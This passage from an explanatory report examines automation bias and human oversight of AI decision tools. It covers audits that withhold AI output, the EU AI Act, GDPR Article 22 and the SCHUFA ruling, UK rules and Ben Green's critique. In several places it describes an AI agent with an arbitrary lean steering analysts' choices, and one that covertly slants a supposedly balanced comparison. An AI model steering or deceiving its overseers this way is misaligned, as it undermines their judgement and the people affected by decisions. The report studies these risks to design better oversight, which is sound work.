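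The benefit for experts is encouraging, because an alert leaves the judgement to them and gives them no answer to copy. For example, an asylum tool could mark that an interview contains two different dates and link to both passages, without calling them inconsistent. The caseworker would then read the applicant's explanation about the calendars. But alerts require time and skill, so they would help less in an office with a long queue or inexperienced staff.

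The AI's suggestions in the chess experiment were highly accurate, so the experiment didn't test bad alerts. Alerts can't cause someone to copy a wrong answer, but they can cause errors of omission if people stop looking where the tool gives no alert. This may be why the NHS mammogram readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. Alerts are therefore safest when staff must still examine the whole case.

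### Making the case for both options

Anthropic's analysts mostly heard an argument for only one side of a question with two defensible answers. The natural remedy is for the agent to make the best case for each option before the analyst chooses. This could reveal an arbitrary lean, which a confidence rating or an accuracy figure could not.

No trial seems to have tested this remedy yet against an agent with a randomly chosen lean. The closest evidence comes from research on "evaluative AI", in which a tool presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who used such a tool did not make better decisions than people who had no AI or other kinds of AI support. Those who received explanations also took longer than those who had only a recommendation or no AI.

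That result is discouraging for questions with a right answer, but it may not apply to choices between defensible options. The aim there is to keep an AI's arbitrary preference from determining the choice, which a test of accuracy cannot measure. Researchers could give one group an agent that argues for a randomly chosen side and another group an agent that argues for both sides in random order. They would then measure how much the assigned side changed people's choices in the first group and how much the order changed them in the second. If the first effect were 72 points again and the second were 10, presenting both sides would have removed most of the influence.

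Such an agent could still favor one option, for example by writing three specific points for it and three vague ones for the other, and the user would probably think the result was balanced. Having a separate agent write each case might help, as long as neither has information about which option the other favors.

*Innovating with Generative AI* proposes having AI make the strongest possible case for an idea before people score it, to counter evaluators' tendency to focus too much on what could go wrong. This deliberately biases evaluators toward approval, so it would be useful only if they really are too cautious, and they should know that the AI is arguing for one side.

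### Withholding the output at random

None of these safeguards measures how much an organisation's tool influences its staff. The organisation can measure this by using randomised display as a regular audit, withholding the AI's output in a random share of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) develops statistical methods for this design, including rules for when to provide a recommendation and when to follow it. The design works even where the law requires a person to decide, because it changes only whether that person sees the AI's output.

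An audit like this does not make anyone less susceptible, but it can reveal a lean as well as errors. Its cost depends on how good the tool is. If AI help raises accuracy by 11.8 points, as it did in Chanda and colleagues' study, withholding it from 10% of cases causes about 1.2 extra errors per 100 cases overall. Withholding it from fewer cases reduces this cost but lengthens the audit. With N cases in total and a share h withheld, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a shift d at the 5% level if

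N ≈ 1.96 / (d² × h × (1 − h))

| Share of cases withheld | Total cases needed to detect a five-point shift | Cases decided without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,140 | about 1,570 |
| 10% | about 8,710 | about 870 |
| 5% | about 16,500 | about 825 |

Withholding the tool from 10% of cases instead of 50% nearly halves the number of people who miss out on it, but the audit needs almost three times as many cases. Going down to 5% spares very few more people and nearly doubles the audit's length. Only a large organisation, or several small ones that pool their cases, could run such an audit within a year.

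A gentler alternative to withholding the output is to delay it. In a random tenth of cases, staff would record a provisional decision before seeing the output, then revise that decision if they wished. Everyone affected would still benefit from the tool, and the organisation could use the provisional decisions to estimate roughly what staff would have done without it. To prevent the expectation of advice from changing those decisions, the organisation would also need to withhold the output completely in some cases.

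### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard that makes people trust their own judgement more can help only if that judgement is sometimes better than the AI's. In both Everett's and Chanda's studies, physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 cases where it disagreed with a physician and one of the two was right. Making those physicians more sceptical of all CORA's outputs would probably have lowered their accuracy.

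These studies probably make people look less useful than they are in practice. Physicians and models read the same written cases, so the physicians had no patient to examine and no information that the models lacked. At work, people often do have such information, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. Their disagreement with a tool deserves attention more often when they have more of it.

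Safeguards can also require less work if they apply only where the tool tends to fail. In the earlier example, where the AI is wrong in ten of 100 cases, seven of the ten errors might fall in 20 cases that staff can identify in advance, such as interviews involving two calendars.

| Where the safeguard applies | Wrong recommendations no longer accepted | Right recommendations newly rejected | Break-even harm ratio |
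|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| The 20 error-prone cases | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The targeted safeguard keeps 70% of the benefit and avoids most of the downside. It would be worth using even if rejecting good advice were as harmful as accepting bad advice. To find the error-prone cases, an organisation would have to check a sample of outputs against the original evidence, including outputs that nobody has questioned.

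This arithmetic is little help for choices between defensible options, because there are no wrong recommendations to count. In those cases, an organisation may reasonably accept slower work to keep the tool from pushing thousands of decisions in the same direction.

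## Does a legal duty of human oversight protect the people affected?

Human oversight means that a person reviews AI outputs and can overrule them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and European and British data protection law puts extra conditions on decisions in which no person played a real part. Such rules protect an applicant or a patient only if reviewers notice and correct wrong outputs. We can therefore judge each rule by whether it requires evidence that reviewers detect errors or only requires that there be a reviewer.

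### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, including many tools for hiring, credit assessment and migration, and some AI in medical devices. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
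- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Article 14 names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, but people can be aware of a bias and still be subject to it. Many of Vicente and Matute's participants relied on an AI even after noticing that it made mistakes. Article 14 does not specify how many errors reviewers should catch, or require anyone to test the reviewers. It does require that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a court or standards body might one day interpret that word as requiring evidence that the oversight works.

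Providers also control only some of the causes of automation bias. The company that sells a tool can add a warning to the screen, but the hospital or agency that uses it decides how much time staff have for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the Act's division of responsibility between providers and the organizations that use their tools as asymmetric.

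When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). If the same blurred photograph misleads both people, the share could be as high as 40%. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

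Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover an adviser that secretly promotes a harmful product, but it probably would not cover an agent that makes an honest case for one of two defensible methods, even if the agent determines which method most people choose.

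The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both new dates.

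### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee sign every decision.

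In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

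Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold, and the Court considered them in turn.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, so this condition was met.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Because lenders draw strongly on the score, the score itself has a significant effect.

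In these circumstances, the score is already an automated decision, whatever a bank employee does afterwards. The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's action as a decision would create a loophole. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Under the Court's reading, SCHUFA may produce such scores only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. OQ would also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

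This is the closest any of these laws comes to regulating influence, because the Court considered how lenders use the score, not just who signs the decision. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the conclusion depends on the finding that banks nearly always refuse applicants with low scores. That finding has the same weakness as a low override rate, because banks might have refused most of these applicants anyway because of their income and debts. If so, the score changed few decisions and hardly played the "determining role" that the Court described.

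The judgment also does not settle what happens when lenders follow a score less closely. A European loan committee that worked like BancaMia's, discussing each file for several minutes with the score available, would probably fall outside the ruling even if the score changed some of its decisions. Article 22 therefore offers some protection when lenders rely almost entirely on a score, but little when the score only partly influences them.

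### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

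The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026 and are more permissive than the old ones. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the old rules as a general prohibition with narrow exceptions. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

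Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services, where a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An override button might meet that standard even if nobody ever pressed it.

For everyone else, the main guide is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which was still a draft in August 2026. It comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO expects a reviewer to assess the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. Every decision needs this review, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.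 Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a code will follow and that courts must take it into account.

Many employers seem to fall short of this standard. The ICO studied over 30 of them, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that they were in practice making solely automated ones. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the manager's rejections as solely automated.

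Managers do this to save time, as an invented example shows. If an employer has 1,000 applicants, 600 of them rated red, and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing everyone takes 50 hours and skipping the red candidates saves 30. The candidates who most need a reviewer to find an error are therefore the least likely to be reviewed. The ICO says employers can either review every candidate properly or admit that the rejections are automated, in which case the safeguards apply.

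But a reviewer can meet all the ICO's criteria and still be strongly influenced. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had the authority to reject the agent's suggestions, knew the methods and worked with the data for about an hour, but a coin flip largely determined which methods they chose. If they had been deciding about real applicants, their involvement would probably have counted as meaningful, and the safeguards for automated decisions would not have applied. So an applicant whose reviewer sincerely accepts a slanted argument can have fewer rights under these provisions than one whom a machine rejects without human involvement.

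The caseworker in the asylum example is harder to classify. A caseworker who reads only the summary has arguably not taken the relevant data into account. But the draft guidance defines a "decision" as a conclusion or outcome, so a summary may not count as one, and the rules on automated decisions might never apply.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the lending and pretrial experiments with Chen, thinks governments rely on human oversight without good reason. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require meaningful human review. For example, Washington State lets government agencies use facial recognition in certain cases only if high-impact decisions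 are subject to "meaningful human review", and Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems.

Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies require of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they give governments a false sense of security about flawed tools and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who operate them.

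The second argument can hold even if reviewers catch many errors. Suppose an agency would normally insist on a tool that wrongly refuses no more than 5% of claimants. Because officials will review the results, it accepts a cheaper tool that wrongly refuses 12%. If the officials catch 40% of these errors, 7.2% of claimants are still wrongly refused, which is more than with the better tool and no review. The officials would have to catch 58% of the errors (1 − 5/12) to make up for the agency's lower standard. Students in Skitka's flight simulator resisted only about 35% of the aid's wrong instructions.

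When OQ challenged her score, SCHUFA said the lenders were the real decision-makers, but a lender could not have explained the score to her. A public agency can shift responsibility in the same way by telling a wrongly refused claimant that an official was free to overrule the tool. That official may have had dozens of other files to get through. Green has noted that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)).

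It is difficult to establish how often oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse tools, because that depends on which tools they would have bought if nobody had promised a review. Some agencies might have bought the same tools and used them without review, in which case even a weak reviewer would be an improvement.

### What reviewers can still do

The main reply to Green is that imperfect review is still useful. Review is most likely to work when the reviewer has information the tool lacks, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did when they caught scores that were wrongly low. An official who sees only the tool's output and has two minutes to approve it has little chance of finding an error.

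A reviewer can also consider things that a tool was not designed to weigh, as judges in Virginia seem to have done in showing leniency to young defendants. A count of detected errors would miss this benefit, because the reviewer isn't correcting a mistake. It would also miss the harm if judges showed this leniency only to some groups.

Finally, people affected by a decision need someone to appeal to. An appeal may also be a better way to find errors than routine review, because the person appealing can say where to look. An asylum applicant could tell a reviewer that two dates come from different calendars, and the reviewer would then have to check only one passage of the transcript. But this works only if applicants know that officials used an AI summary and can see what was in it. If they do not, as Open Rights Group says of asylum applicants in the UK, they may never learn which mistake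 to point out.

Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that a government agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool. This would slow the adoption of good tools as well as bad ones, and Green designed it for governments, so it would not cover a bank or a private employer. But unlike the laws above, it would require evidence about the people overseeing the algorithm.

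### Which rules require evidence?

| Rule or proposal | What it asks for | Does it require evidence that reviewers detect errors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewers who can understand and overrule the system and remain aware of automation bias | Not explicitly |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions | No, but how closely lenders follow a score can matter |
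| UK Act of 2025 | Safeguards where no person was meaningfully involved | No |
| ICO draft guidance | Active review of every decision and a record of it | No |
| Green's proposal | Justification and public approval before use | Yes |

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, took a different approach and required an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit examines the tool, but not what recruiters do with its recommendations. They may correct a bias, pass it on or add one of their own.

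The ICO's *Human review*, an audit checklist, comes closest of the existing guidance to passing the test. It asks organisations to write a test plan with a target accuracy rate, log every override and the reasons for it, give reviewers a manageable caseload and report the results to senior managers. However, the accuracy target mainly concerns the AI's outputs, and an override log records only the errors that reviewers caught. The checklist also suggests deliberately giving reviewers misleading information to ensure that their input is meaningful. This would test the reviewers directly, but the ICO lists it only as an option.

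### What the evidence would contain

To show that its reviewers detect errors, an organisation would need cases in which it knew the AI output was wrong. It could find real errors by checking a random sample of outputs against the original evidence, or plant errors in ordinary work and remove them before they affected anyone.

The set would have to be fairly large. If reviewers catch all of ten errors, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, since reviewers who catch 74% of errors would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. To estimate a detection rate p to within w either way, with 95% confidence, an organisation needs roughly this many errors:

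n ≈ 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / w²

If the true rate is about 60% and the organisation wants to know it to within ten percentage points, it needs about 92 errors. A tool that is wrong in 2% of cases makes 92 errors in about 4,600 cases, and somebody would have to check every case thoroughly. Planting errors is much quicker, but they have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. Reviewers who know about the tests may also become more alert, which is good for the people affected but makes the result a poor guide to what would happen if the tests stopped.

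The organisation would also have to report how often reviewers wrongly overrule correct outputs. A regulator who saw only a high detection rate could miss that the review was causing more errors than it prevented.

The tests would also have to reflect normal working conditions. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors with 20 minutes per file may catch far fewer with two minutes. The organisation should report results separately for different groups of applicants and for different kinds of error, especially omissions. It should also keep each AI output alongside the final decision. Otherwise, a court hearing an appeal will be unable to tell what the reviewer saw.

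Even a strict duty to detect errors would not address AI output that sways a person toward one of two defensible options, since neither choice is an error. Detecting this influence would mean comparing decisions made with and without the AI's output, which none of these laws expressly requires.
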